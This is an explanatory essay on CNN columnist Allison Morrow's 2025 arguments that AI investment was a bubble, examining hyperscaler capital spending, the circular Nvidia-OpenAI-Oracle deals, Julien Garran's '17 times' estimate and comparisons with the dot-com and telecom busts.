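# Allison Morrow's AI bubble arguments: capital spending, circular deals and returns

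## Morrow's columns and what a bubble is

Allison Morrow writes Nightcap, CNN's business newsletter. In 2025 she wrote a series of columns arguing that investment in artificial intelligence (AI) looked like a bubble, similar to the one that formed around internet companies in the late 1990s and burst in 2000. Her three reasons were that technology companies were spending very large sums on data centers (the buildings full of specialized chips that run AI systems), that some AI companies were financing one another, and that the businesses buying AI tools had gained little extra revenue or savings from them.

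The boom Morrow was writing about began with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies want, was the most visible winner. Its value rose 300% in two years, as Allyn reported in *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025). Analysts call Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's owner) hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centers. All four were raising their forecasts for capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

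Nightcap began as a newsletter. *CNN Business expands Nightcap franchise* (Ahmed, 2022) reports that CNN added a weekly online show of the same name in June 2022, with a different host, Jon Sarlin. CNN (2022) pitched the show at "the new generation of investors, influencers and curious consumers", and Morrow writes for similar readers. CNN runs versions of her newsletter pieces on its website under the label "Analysis by Allison Morrow", and other outlets reprint them, including the Colorado television station KRDO and the newspaper Egypt Independent. A typical column mixes market figures, quotations from analysts who spoke to her, and her own opinions, many of them expressed as jokes. These take some care to tell apart, because the sharpest lines often come from the people she interviews.

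### Three claims in one word

A bubble is a period in which asset prices rise well above what the assets' future earnings can justify, usually followed by a sharp fall. Bubbles are hard to identify because future earnings have to be forecast. If a share will pay its owner $10 next year, with payments growing at a steady rate g after that, and investors want a yearly return of r, the textbook value of the share is 10 / (r − g). If investors want 8% and expect growth of 3%, the share is worth $200. If they expect growth of 6%, it is worth $500. Whether a $500 price is a sign of a bubble depends on whether 6% is a reasonable forecast, which nobody can tell from the price alone.

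This is why competent people disagreed about the stock market in 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, argued in July that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued relative to fundamentals than the top ten had been at the peak of the dot-com era, as Nolan reported in *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (2025). In November, Nolan's *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (2025) laid out the opposite case, that AI was a boom and not yet a bubble, partly because price-earnings multiples (share prices divided by yearly profit per share) were well below their dot-com peaks. Gary Smith, an economist interviewed for Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, saw another bubble forming in overheated stock prices.

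All of these people were arguing about prices. But people also often use "AI is a bubble" to mean two other things. One is that the companies building data centers will never earn enough from them to cover the cost. The other is that the technology does not work, or at least does not do anything that people need. Someone can hold any one of these views without the others, and the evidence for each is different. We need share prices and earnings forecasts to judge whether prices are too high, the building companies' revenue and costs to judge whether the spending will pay off, and tests and users' results to judge whether the technology works.

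Prices can be too high even when the technology is sound, as happened with fiber-optic cable. During the dot-com years, companies borrowed to lay cable before there was demand for it, as Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment group D.A. Davidson, recounted to Allyn. Bloomberg's *'I Believe It's a Bubble'* (2025) opens with the technology writer George Gilder still promising, in late 2000, that a new economy was emerging from fiber optics. Gilder was right about the cable, which still carries the internet, but many of the investors who paid for it too early lost their money. Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, made the same point about AI in early 2025, telling the Financial Times that AI would certainly change the world but that some people were "confusing that with the investments being successful". Axios' *Yes, AI is in a bubble. No, it's not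 just hype* (2025) combines the same two views in its headline.

Better technology could also make the spending look worse. Morrow's first big AI column of 2025 was about such a case.

### From DeepSeek to Siri

Morrow's *DeepSeek just blew up the AI industry's narrative* (2025) appeared on January 28, 2025, the day after technology shares crashed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a language model called R1 that seemed to match the leading American chatbots at a fraction of the cost. Morrow reported the company's claim that it had built the base model for less than $6 million, using about 2,000 Nvidia chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and that model used 25,000 chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Morrow put the loss in market value at $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any stock up to then, while Mok's *Taking Stock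 of the DeepSeek Shock* puts it at $589 billion.

Morrow questioned how much AI companies needed to spend. Technology executives had told investors that progress in AI required ever more chips and power, but she argued that if a small budget could buy a comparable model, those requirements "may end up being wildly overblown". Luria, whom she interviewed, went further. He called OpenAI's design of better models "valid and important" but its construction of enormous data centers "ridiculous". Morrow also distinguished the technology from the spending, writing that "AI isn't dead." She quoted analysts at the brokerage Wedbush, who thought that a cheap chatbot was very different from the broader infrastructure that Nvidia supplied, and she acknowledged that Wall Street tends to overreact.

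Two months later, commentators were calling Apple a laggard because it had postponed an AI version of Siri, its voice assistant. In *Apple's AI isn't a letdown. AI is the letdown*, which CNN published on March 27, 2025, Morrow argued that the fault lay with the technology rather than with Apple. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had said on his podcast that companies building with generative AI had to be more comfortable with mistakes. Morrow disagreed, using Apple's own advertised example, in which a traveler's child asks Siri when mom's flight lands and at which airport. She wrote that the feature saves several tedious steps if the answer is always correct, but that a 2% chance of error makes it useless because it means a 2% chance of leaving mom stranded.

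This is too strict as a general rule. A tool that is wrong one time in fifty can still be worth having where errors do little harm or are easy to spot, as in a first draft of an email. The flight example works because the only way to check Siri's answer is to look up the flight, which is the work Siri was supposed to save. So Morrow had a good argument about one class of consumer product, but she still called language models "fascinating science" with huge potential and some early commercial successes, naming ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Werdmuller (2025), in a blog post of the same title, welcomed seeing this kind of skepticism in a major outlet.

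Neither column contains the word "bubble". The Apple column comes closest to the subject when Morrow says that companies were pushing AI into products that customers had not asked for, because Wall Street wanted them to.

Her other theme that year was hype about jobs. Lutz Fernandez, in *AI is Already Disempowering Workers Through Hype*, quotes Morrow describing chief executives' warnings that AI will replace their staff as "a modern spin on a strategy as old as time", which keeps people working by making them afraid. A CNN column from the end of May 2025 similarly criticized Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for saying that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The columnist called this "part of the AI hype machine" and objected that Amodei had cited no research for the figure. Slashdot's *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs*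 credits the column to "CNN's senior business writer", which may well mean Morrow but is weaker evidence than a byline.

### "The AI vibe shift is upon us"

Morrow's column *The AI vibe shift is upon us* (2025) covers prices, spending and technology. It came out shortly before an August 22 speech by Jay Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, in a week when technology shares were falling. Morrow listed six recent events that were making investors, businesses and customers reconsider AI, though the events do not all support the same claim.

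| Sign of trouble in Morrow's list | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Meta froze hiring, after offering AI specialists signing bonuses of $100 million, and was reportedly thinking of shrinking its AI division | The spending will not pay off |
| Altman was using the word "bubble" in interviews | Prices are too high |
| GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, was "a flop" | The technology does not work as promised |
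| CoreWeave, a cloud computing company that Nvidia backs, lost nearly 40% of its value in just over a week | Prices are too high |
| Researchers at MIT reported that 95% of companies' generative AI programs had failed to raise revenue | The spending will not pay off |
| Anthropic and OpenAI were selling to the US government for next to nothing while burning cash | The spending will not pay off |

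Half the list is about spending, and only the item on GPT-5 is directly about the quality of the technology. That item has also aged the worst. OpenAI had promoted the model as having PhD-level ability, so the disappointing launch was evidence that the company had oversold it, but poor evidence about where the technology was going. Later models are far better than GPT-5.

Meta's hiring freeze is weaker evidence of a bubble than it looks. Meta may have decided that it overpaid in the bidding war for staff, and Mike O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Morrow that the pay packages were "a sign the spending was going over the top". But Morrow's larger argument depends on spending on buildings and chips, and Nolan reported in the same week that Meta and the other three hyperscalers had raised their forecasts for capital spending.

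CoreWeave's fall shows that investors had become less willing to pay for its shares. It doesn't show whether the earlier price was unjustified, since a market can overreact downward as well as upward. For example, anyone who had read Nvidia's bad day in January as the end of the boom would have been wrong by November. Morrow also mentioned a rush for "disaster puts", options that pay out if the market drops steeply and so work as a form of insurance. Demand for them measures how worried investors are, but those worries may be mistaken.

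The MIT figure and the government deals bear more directly on returns. The MIT report was about businesses that buy AI. When a business gains nothing from a tool it has paid for, the seller loses revenue only later, if the customer cancels. The government deals were about the sellers. A very low price may simply be a way to win a large customer who will pay more in future, as plenty of software companies have done when starting out. Morrow's stronger point is in the second half of her sentence, where she says that Anthropic and OpenAI "lack demonstrable paths to profitability". That claim is about the companies' whole business, and she would need their accounts to support it.

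Morrow gave only one word of Altman's remarks, which he made at a dinner with reporters in mid-August. The Verge published them and Nolan quoted them at length. Altman compared the mood around AI with the dot-com bubble and said that investors as a whole were overexcited. He called the valuations of some startups "insane", referring to companies with three employees that were raising hundreds of millions of dollars, and he expected some investors to get "very burnt". He also said that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time, that its long-term value would outweigh the losses, and that people should expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

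Altman agreed that prices were too high, at least in places, but rejected the other two claims. Morrow's summary is accurate as far as it goes, but a reader could easily think that the head of OpenAI had begun to doubt his own project, when he was announcing a much bigger one. Altman also had little to lose by calling other people's startups overpriced. Dan Ives of Wedbush would not go even that far. He told Nolan that there might be froth in some private companies but that this was "a 1996 moment", with years of growth to come, and not 1999.

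Morrow wrote that it was "too soon" to declare an AI winter, a correction or a bursting bubble, and noted that tariffs, mixed retail earnings and the White House's pressure on the Federal Reserve were also weighing on the market. O'Rourke suspected "a larger correction", while Rob Haworth, an investment strategist at US Bank Asset Management Group, had told one of her colleagues that the fall might be "just a pause that may refresh". Morrow wrote that "maybe" he was right.

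She gave the last word to Ed Zitron, whom *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025) introduces as an author, podcaster, publicist and one of AI's biggest critics. Zitron told her that the bubble would burst through "a series of sentiment shifts" rather than in one event, and that AI had never proven its worth outside of hype. This is much harsher than anything Morrow had written under her own name, and as recently as March she had credited ChatGPT and Claude with commercial success. But she introduced Zitron by saying that even AI's biggest critics thought "the downfall won't happen overnight", wording that takes a downfall for granted and hedges mostly about its timing.

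Zitron's version of the argument is hard to test. If a bubble can burst through a series of changes in mood, any bad week counts as part of the collapse and any good week as a delay. Moods also reverse, and in April 2026 Thompson (2026), in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived*, used Morrow's phrase for a change in the opposite direction, from too few customers for AI to too little computing power to serve them.

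Morrow kept discussing the subject through the autumn of 2025. She appeared on Zitron's podcast, Better Offline, in September, and in October she interviewed Julien Garran, an analyst whose view of the boom was far more drastic than Haworth's or O'Rourke's.

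## Data-center spending and the dot-com comparison

Garran and Morrow both thought that companies were spending too much on AI. The argument is that companies must earn back very large sums before the chips lose their value, and the revenue from AI is far too small for that. If this is true, the data centers will lose money even if the technology works well.

In January 2025 Morrow doubted whether AI needed so many chips and so much power, because DeepSeek had managed with far less, and in August she wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had no demonstrable route to profit. Her January doubt has not held up well. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". But a shortage only shows that customers want computing power at today's prices,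 which may be too low to cover the cost of building, so we need to know how much revenue would be enough.

### What the chips have to earn

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That growth rate implies that they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $455 billion, compared with roughly $250 billion in all of 2024. The four companies raised their forecasts for 2026 during the year.

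| Company | 2026 capital spending, forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion lower than its July figure, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

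Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips. It wants a 10% yearly return on its money, and half of the revenue the chips bring in goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. If C is the outlay, r the return, n the number of years the chips last and m the share of revenue left after running costs, the revenue it needs each year is

C × r / [m × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)]

This comes to about $46 billion a year if the chips last six years, or about $80 billion a year if they last three.

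The real sums are several times larger. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centers. If all four companies divide their 2026 spending this way, they will spend about $475 billion on equipment. On the same assumptions, the companies would need about $218 billion of extra revenue a year if the equipment lasts six years, and $382 billion if it lasts three. These figures cover only one year's equipment purchases and exclude the buildings.

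Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years and its data centers over seven to 40. Depreciation is the yearly charge for an asset's falling value, and a longer assumed life makes it smaller. A company that raises the assumed life of its chips from three years to six therefore reports higher profits now, though it has spent the same amount of cash.

Chips can lose their value long before they stop working. If a new design does the same job with much less electricity, owners of old chips have to charge less to compete, and Nvidia was already shipping its next design, Vera Rubin, in the autumn of 2026. But when computing power is scarce, old chips keep earning money because buyers will pay extra for whatever is available. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that computing power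 bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power bought under long contracts. An assumed useful life of six years therefore looked reasonable in 2026, but it would look much less so in a glut, when owners would most need their chips to keep earning for that long.

### Garran and the "17 times" figure

In her October 18, 2025 column, Morrow reported that ten unprofitable AI startups had together gained nearly $1 trillion in value. A startup's valuation usually comes from its latest funding round, in which a few investors buy a small part of the company and so set a price for all of it. Investors had not put $1 trillion into the ten companies, and the companies' valuations could fall by half without any data center shutting down. But the startups pay for computing power with the money they raise, so lower valuations would eventually reduce what they can spend.

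The column also included Morrow's interview with Julien Garran, who once led the commodities strategy team at the bank UBS and now works at the MacroStrategy Partnership, a research firm with 220 institutional clients. Garran and others at the firm had written a note calling AI a bubble 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times the size of the 2008 real estate bubble. Goldstein explains how Garran arrived at this estimate in *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy*.

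Garran started from an idea of the 19th-century Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. On Garran's reading, an economy invests its capital efficiently when the average company borrows at two percentage points above the growth rate of nominal GDP (total output before adjusting for inflation). If nominal GDP grows by 5% a year, companies should pay about 7%. If they pay only 5%, projects that would have failed at 7% go ahead, and some of the money is wasted. Garran estimated how much capital cheap credit had misdirected as a share of GDP and compared this with the same estimate for earlier bubbles.

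As Goldstein points out, this total includes housing, offices, venture capital and NFTs (digital collectibles) as well as AI. By June 2026 Garran's estimate had reached two-thirds of GDP, according to the podcast digest Pod Street Week (2026). If he means US GDP, his estimate is about $20 trillion. The four hyperscalers have spent just over $2 trillion on all their capital projects ever, so most of the "17 times" must be something other than data centers.

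The comparison with the dot-com years has another weakness, because credit was fairly expensive then. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from around 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% by May 2000 (Fortune, 2025). A method based on cheap credit will probably find a small bubble in those years, however absurd the share prices were, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. The method also doesn't account for what the money bought, so it would give the same result for a useful data center and an empty one.

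### Whether AI can sell, and whether it had stopped improving

Two of Garran's arguments were about AI itself. He said nobody could build a commercially valuable application on a language model, because the product would be too generic to sell (a game, for example), would repeat material in the public domain, or would run into copyright problems. He also said more computing power would no longer improve the models.

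The claim about commercial value has turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, though its customers may yet decide that they overpaid. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought a lot of expensive short-term computing power and took a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.

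Garran was more accurate about prices. He had argued that developers would have little power to charge more because rivals could easily copy their models. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and that its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the charitable charge, fell from 19% to 15%. The company has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so Anthropic needs to sell several times as much to meet those commitments.

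Garran proposed a test of his claim that AI progress had reached a limit. If a new model cost ten times as much as the last one and was not much better, he would take that as evidence of the limit. He thought this had already happened. He put the cost of OpenAI's models at $50 million for GPT-3, $500 million for GPT-4 and $5 billion for GPT-5, which had arrived late and seemed to him no great improvement. He also cited a study in which AI completed between 1.5% and 34% of the tasks at a software company.

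Later models have not borne this out. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), introduced in the same month as Morrow's interview, gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best system then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

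METR, which evaluates AI models, found similar progress in software. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, and METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026).

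So Garran's own test showed no wall in 2025. His worry about cost is harder to dismiss. Models can keep improving while each improvement costs more than customers will pay for it, and we can't tell from the freelance projects or METR's tasks whether that is happening. In June 2026, Garran and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, were still arguing that no part of the AI supply chain was commercially viable.

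### How the two booms compare

The Nasdaq index, which included most of the internet companies, rose more than fivefold between 1995 and March 2000. It then lost nearly 80% of its value by 2002, according to The Daily Upside's *Overenthusiastic or Just Right?* Many of the internet companies had never made a profit. Today nearly all companies in the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, are profitable, according to a podcast by the broker Interactive Brokers.

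This difference is real but smaller than it looks. The companies that lost money in the 1990s were publicly traded, so an index could include them. The ten startups in Morrow's column aren't in the Nasdaq-100 because they are private.

Price-earnings ratios also look much healthier than in 2000. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares closed at $125.53 on November 20, 2026. The company had just reported quarterly earnings of $2.70 a share, or $10.80 a year at that pace, so investors were paying less than 12 times earnings for a business whose profits had doubled in a year.

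However, a low price-to-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the earnings last. Market strategist Joshi told Fortune (2026) that the boom's profits relied on "stratospheric and unsustainable profit margins". Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. If competition halved its earnings, the same share price would be more than 23 times earnings.

Accounting rules make the problem worse. When Alphabet buys $6 billion of servers, the seller records the whole sale at once, but Alphabet deducts only $1 billion a year from its profit. The combined profits of buyers and sellers look unusually high while spending grows, and they will drop when that growth stops. Joshi expected spending to peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027. He said he would reconsider if margins returned to normal without hurting profits.

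The companies paying for the boom have also been much richer than those that laid fiber-optic cable in the 1990s. The cable companies borrowed, while the hyperscalers have mostly been able to use cash from their existing businesses. But the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors, "We can fund this plan." But if spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, the four companies will have to borrow much more unless their income grows very quickly.

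A crash would leave less of lasting value than the dot-com crash did. Cable laid in 1999 was still useful 20 years later, and the companies that bought it at low prices built the modern internet on it. A chip bought in 2026 will be worth little by the mid-2030s. The buildings and their power connections, which make up perhaps a third of the spending, would survive, so the next owners would get them cheaply but have to buy new chips. Unlike the cable networks, though, the data centers of 2026 had customers waiting when they were built.

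That demand is the best reason to think AI is a boom, not a bubble. In the usual pattern, which Thompson takes from the economist Carlota Perez, investors build a new technology's infrastructure too fast and the revenue arrives too slowly. He sees AI in 2026 as a rare exception because revenue has surged along with the spending. He cites the payments company Stripe, which handles sales for thousands of businesses and has said that AI companies are growing their revenue faster than any earlier generation it has seen. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%.

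A year earlier, Goldman Sachs had accepted that AI shares were expensive but said the US economy did not yet show the wider distortions of the late 1990s, according to Fortune (2025).

Adding Anthropic's revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts some money twice, because Anthropic pays those companies for computing power. Anthropic's quarterly growth also slowed from 144% to 47%. Even so, the claim that revenue was far too small was much easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. It is unclear whether revenue can keep growing as fast as the spending, which is rising by more than 80% a year.

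### The share falls and Nvidia's results

AI shares fell heavily in the autumn of 2026, which might seem to prove Morrow right. Alphabet lost almost 13% on October 29, the worst trading day in its history. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on November 5 and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its peak. An index of chip companies briefly fell by double digits that day, according to Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026). By December 4, Nvidia was almost 45% below its October 6 record.

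Each of these falls had causes with little bearing on whether AI will be profitable. Alphabet's investors worried about slower growth in its search business, though some feared that AI was taking the searches. The November 5 sell-off followed midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centers. Such limits would hurt the companies that supply new data centers, but they could make existing ones scarcer and more valuable.

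Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and returned within 11 days during a board investigation into his conduct. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was also examining the company's accounting. On December 4 Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly report and admitted a material weakness in its internal controls, though it said this had caused no misstatement in its past accounts, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

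A 45% drop does not show that the earlier price was unjustified, and neither did CoreWeave's fall in 2025. The absence of a deeper fall does not show that the price was justified either, since the Nasdaq took more than two years to reach its low after March 2000.

Nvidia's results point the other way but are no more decisive. On November 17, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Analysts had expected $108.7 billion and $60.5 billion, according to *Nvidia posts strong earnings amid Jensen Huang exit, reported SEC probe* (Bomey, 2026). But Nvidia's revenue is its customers' spending, so strong sales show that companies are still buying chips, not whether they will earn their money back. During the dot-com boom, makers of fiber-optic equipment also had excellent sales until their customers ran out of money.

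The identity of the customers therefore matters. Hyperscalers supplied $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, whose purchases had nearly tripled in a year. Nvidia has invested in some of these customers.

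## The deals between Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle

Analysts call a deal circular when a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products, directly or through a third company. In the best-known example of 2025, Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to rent computing power from Oracle (an older software company with a growing cloud business), and Oracle bought Nvidia's chips to provide that computing power.

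Morrow's October 18 column discusses the deals only through Garran's answers. He called Nvidia the "last man standing" among the companies funding AI and pointed to the debts of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that is one of OpenAI's main backers. Most of the detailed criticism comes from other people, who argue that Nvidia's sales may overstate the real demand for its chips, that one company's failure may bring down the others, and that the companies may never do what they announced.

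### The 2025 agreements

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, which sets out planned terms but usually doesn't bind the parties to complete the deal. According to OpenAI (2025), the company would build data centers with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. One gigawatt can power as many as 750,000 American homes. The companies planned to have the first gigawatt running in the second half of 2026 and expected to settle the details within weeks.

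OpenAI had also agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027, for 4.5 gigawatts of data-center capacity, according to *Circular thinking*. That averages $60 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to *The NVIDIA &lt;-&gt; OpenAI Circular-Funding Web*, an anonymous online list of these deals, and the total for 2025 was lower because sales had grown during the year.

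The comparison is a little unfair because the payments don't begin until 2027, and AI companies can grow very fast, as Anthropic has. But Oracle is only one of OpenAI's suppliers. The same list puts OpenAI's total commitments for computing power at about $1.4 trillion, or 70 years of its revenue at the late-2025 rate.

The loop joins two separate agreements, and the September announcement did not require OpenAI to pass Nvidia's money on to Oracle. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in December 2025 that OpenAI still got its chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle but wanted to buy them directly (Fortune, 2025). If the plan in the letter of intent had gone ahead, some of the money would have gone from Nvidia to OpenAI and directly back to Nvidia.

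Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave were earlier and closer. Nvidia invested in the company, sold it chips, and then agreed to spend $1.3 billion over several years renting those chips back, according to The Information. CoreWeave could therefore show other customers and investors a large contract before it had much of a business. It now supplies computing power to OpenAI, so it is also part of the larger loop of deals. The rental deal is the clearest case of Nvidia creating demand for its own product, though it also helped CoreWeave win other customers.

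### Following one dollar

Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for new OpenAI shares, OpenAI spends that dollar on computing power from Oracle, and Oracle spends all of it on Nvidia chips. The chips cost Nvidia about 25 cents to supply.

| Company | Change in cash | Revenue recorded | What it has afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −$0.25 | $1 | $1 of OpenAI shares |
| OpenAI | None | None | Computing power to use |
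| Oracle | None | $1 | $1 of chips |

Nvidia doesn't record the investment as a cost, because it has swapped cash for shares. It reports a dollar of sales and 75 cents of profit before other expenses, although nobody outside the three companies has paid for anything. If the shares hold their value, Nvidia has bought a dollar's worth of OpenAI for 25 cents. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia has lost the 25 cents it spent making the chips, or the full dollar if it could have sold them to someone else.

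The real deals are less circular than this. Oracle has to spend part of the rent it receives on buildings, electricity and staff, and it has to buy the chips before OpenAI can use them. OpenAI also needs far more money than Nvidia offered. Pierre Ferragu of the technology analysis firm New Street Research estimated that Nvidia would invest $10 billion for every $35 billion of chips OpenAI bought. *Circular thinking* reports that OpenAI would in effect pay 71% of the price in cash and 29% in shares. After paying about $9 billion in direct costs and investing the $10 billion, Nvidia would still be about $16 billion ahead in cash.

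If the other $25 billion comes from people and businesses paying for ChatGPT, it reflects demand from outside the loop. If it comes from other investors, the sale depends on their hopes for OpenAI, much as it would if Nvidia had supplied the money.

The example shows that a company can report sales without any outside demand, but not that such demand is missing. Nvidia's sales figures would have been the same if OpenAI had bought the chips with another investor's money. To find out whether there is outside demand, we need to know what OpenAI's own customers are paying.

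Most of Nvidia's customers in 2025 did not need funding from Nvidia. In one quarter, three customers accounted for 52% of its sales, and analysts identified them as the hyperscalers Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, according to Fortune. But some of Microsoft's purchases were for OpenAI, and The Information reports that OpenAI spent at least part of Microsoft's $13 billion investment on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. So even the richest buyers' demand is hard to separate from the circular deals.

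### Burry's criticism and Nvidia's reply

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, wrote on social media in November 2025 that "true end demand is ridiculously small" and that dealers were funding almost all of their customers.

Nvidia answered its critics that month in a memo to Wall Street analysts. It said that its investments in other companies were a small fraction of its revenue, that those companies raised most of their money elsewhere, and that it did not resemble accounting frauds such as Enron. Burry replied that he was comparing Nvidia with Cisco, not Enron. Nvidia's denial of fraud doesn't address that comparison, because Cisco, which made network equipment, had real products and profits during the dot-com boom. Its shares still lost most of their value after 2000 because its customers had bought more equipment than they could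 use.

But Burry's claim about end demand was too strong. Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter comes from people and businesses using its models, regardless of who has invested in the company. Nvidia's point about the small size of its investments was good in 2025 but is weaker now. In early 2026 Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI alone, about 25% of its highest quarterly sales.

Another defense is that these deals are ordinary. Fortune (2025) notes that vendor financing, in which a seller gives a buyer credit or capital to pay for the seller's goods, exists to some degree in many industries. Carmakers lend to car buyers, for example, and the demand for cars is still real. However, a car buyer usually repays the loan from a salary unrelated to the carmaker, and the lender can sell the car if the payments stop. By contrast, OpenAI's ability to pay and the resale value of Nvidia's chips both depend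 on the success of AI.

### Telecom lending around 2000

The makers of telephone equipment had the same problem in the late 1990s. New telecom companies wanted to build networks but had little revenue, so the equipment makers lent them money. Lucent, then the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices, largely so that Winstar could buy Lucent's equipment and services.

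The loans raised Lucent's sales while the customers were building their networks. But the customers' revenue grew too slowly to repay the debt, and many of these companies failed when investors stopped providing new money. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent lost the money it had lent and the future orders its growth depended on.

If OpenAI failed, the damage could spread in a similar way. Oracle would lose the tenant it had built data centers for, and CoreWeave would lose a major customer. Nvidia would lose some of its sales, and its OpenAI shares would be worth much less. Even a funding round at a lower valuation would do some damage, because companies that own stakes in AI startups have been counting increases in the value of those stakes as profit and would have to report the drop as a loss.

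The deals differ from those of 2000 in two important ways. Nvidia planned to buy shares in OpenAI, and a company doesn't have to repay its shareholders on a fixed date, so the investment could not itself push OpenAI into default. Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent was and could absorb much larger losses. But Oracle and others must repay their data center loans on fixed dates, and in 2026 Nvidia began to guarantee some of this kind of financing.

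### The $100 billion plan

Ten weeks after the announcement, Nvidia and OpenAI still had not signed a final agreement. Kress said in December 2025 that Nvidia's forecast of roughly $500 billion in demand for its newest systems in 2025 and 2026 did not include work on the new deal. Quartz mentions reports that concerns inside Nvidia had slowed the deal. In early 2026, Nvidia instead bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI in a larger funding round.

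People who had doubted the announcement were right. Nvidia and OpenAI never completed the $100 billion plan, which some investors had treated as money already on its way to OpenAI. Nvidia did make a very large investment, but it was less than a third of the advertised maximum.

The outcome also weakens the complaint about overstated sales, at least for this deal. Nvidia could not have used the $100 billion to inflate its sales if it never invested the money, and Kress had left the deal out of the forecast. Garran's description of Nvidia as the last funder standing looks wrong too, since Amazon and SoftBank put money into the round.

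### The Ohio guarantee

By July 2026 Nvidia was considering a different way to help OpenAI, a guarantee of about $250 billion for a huge data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which SoftBank owns, was planning the campus, and OpenAI would be the tenant. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on the morning of July 27. That day, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described fears that such deals could endanger the wider financial system.

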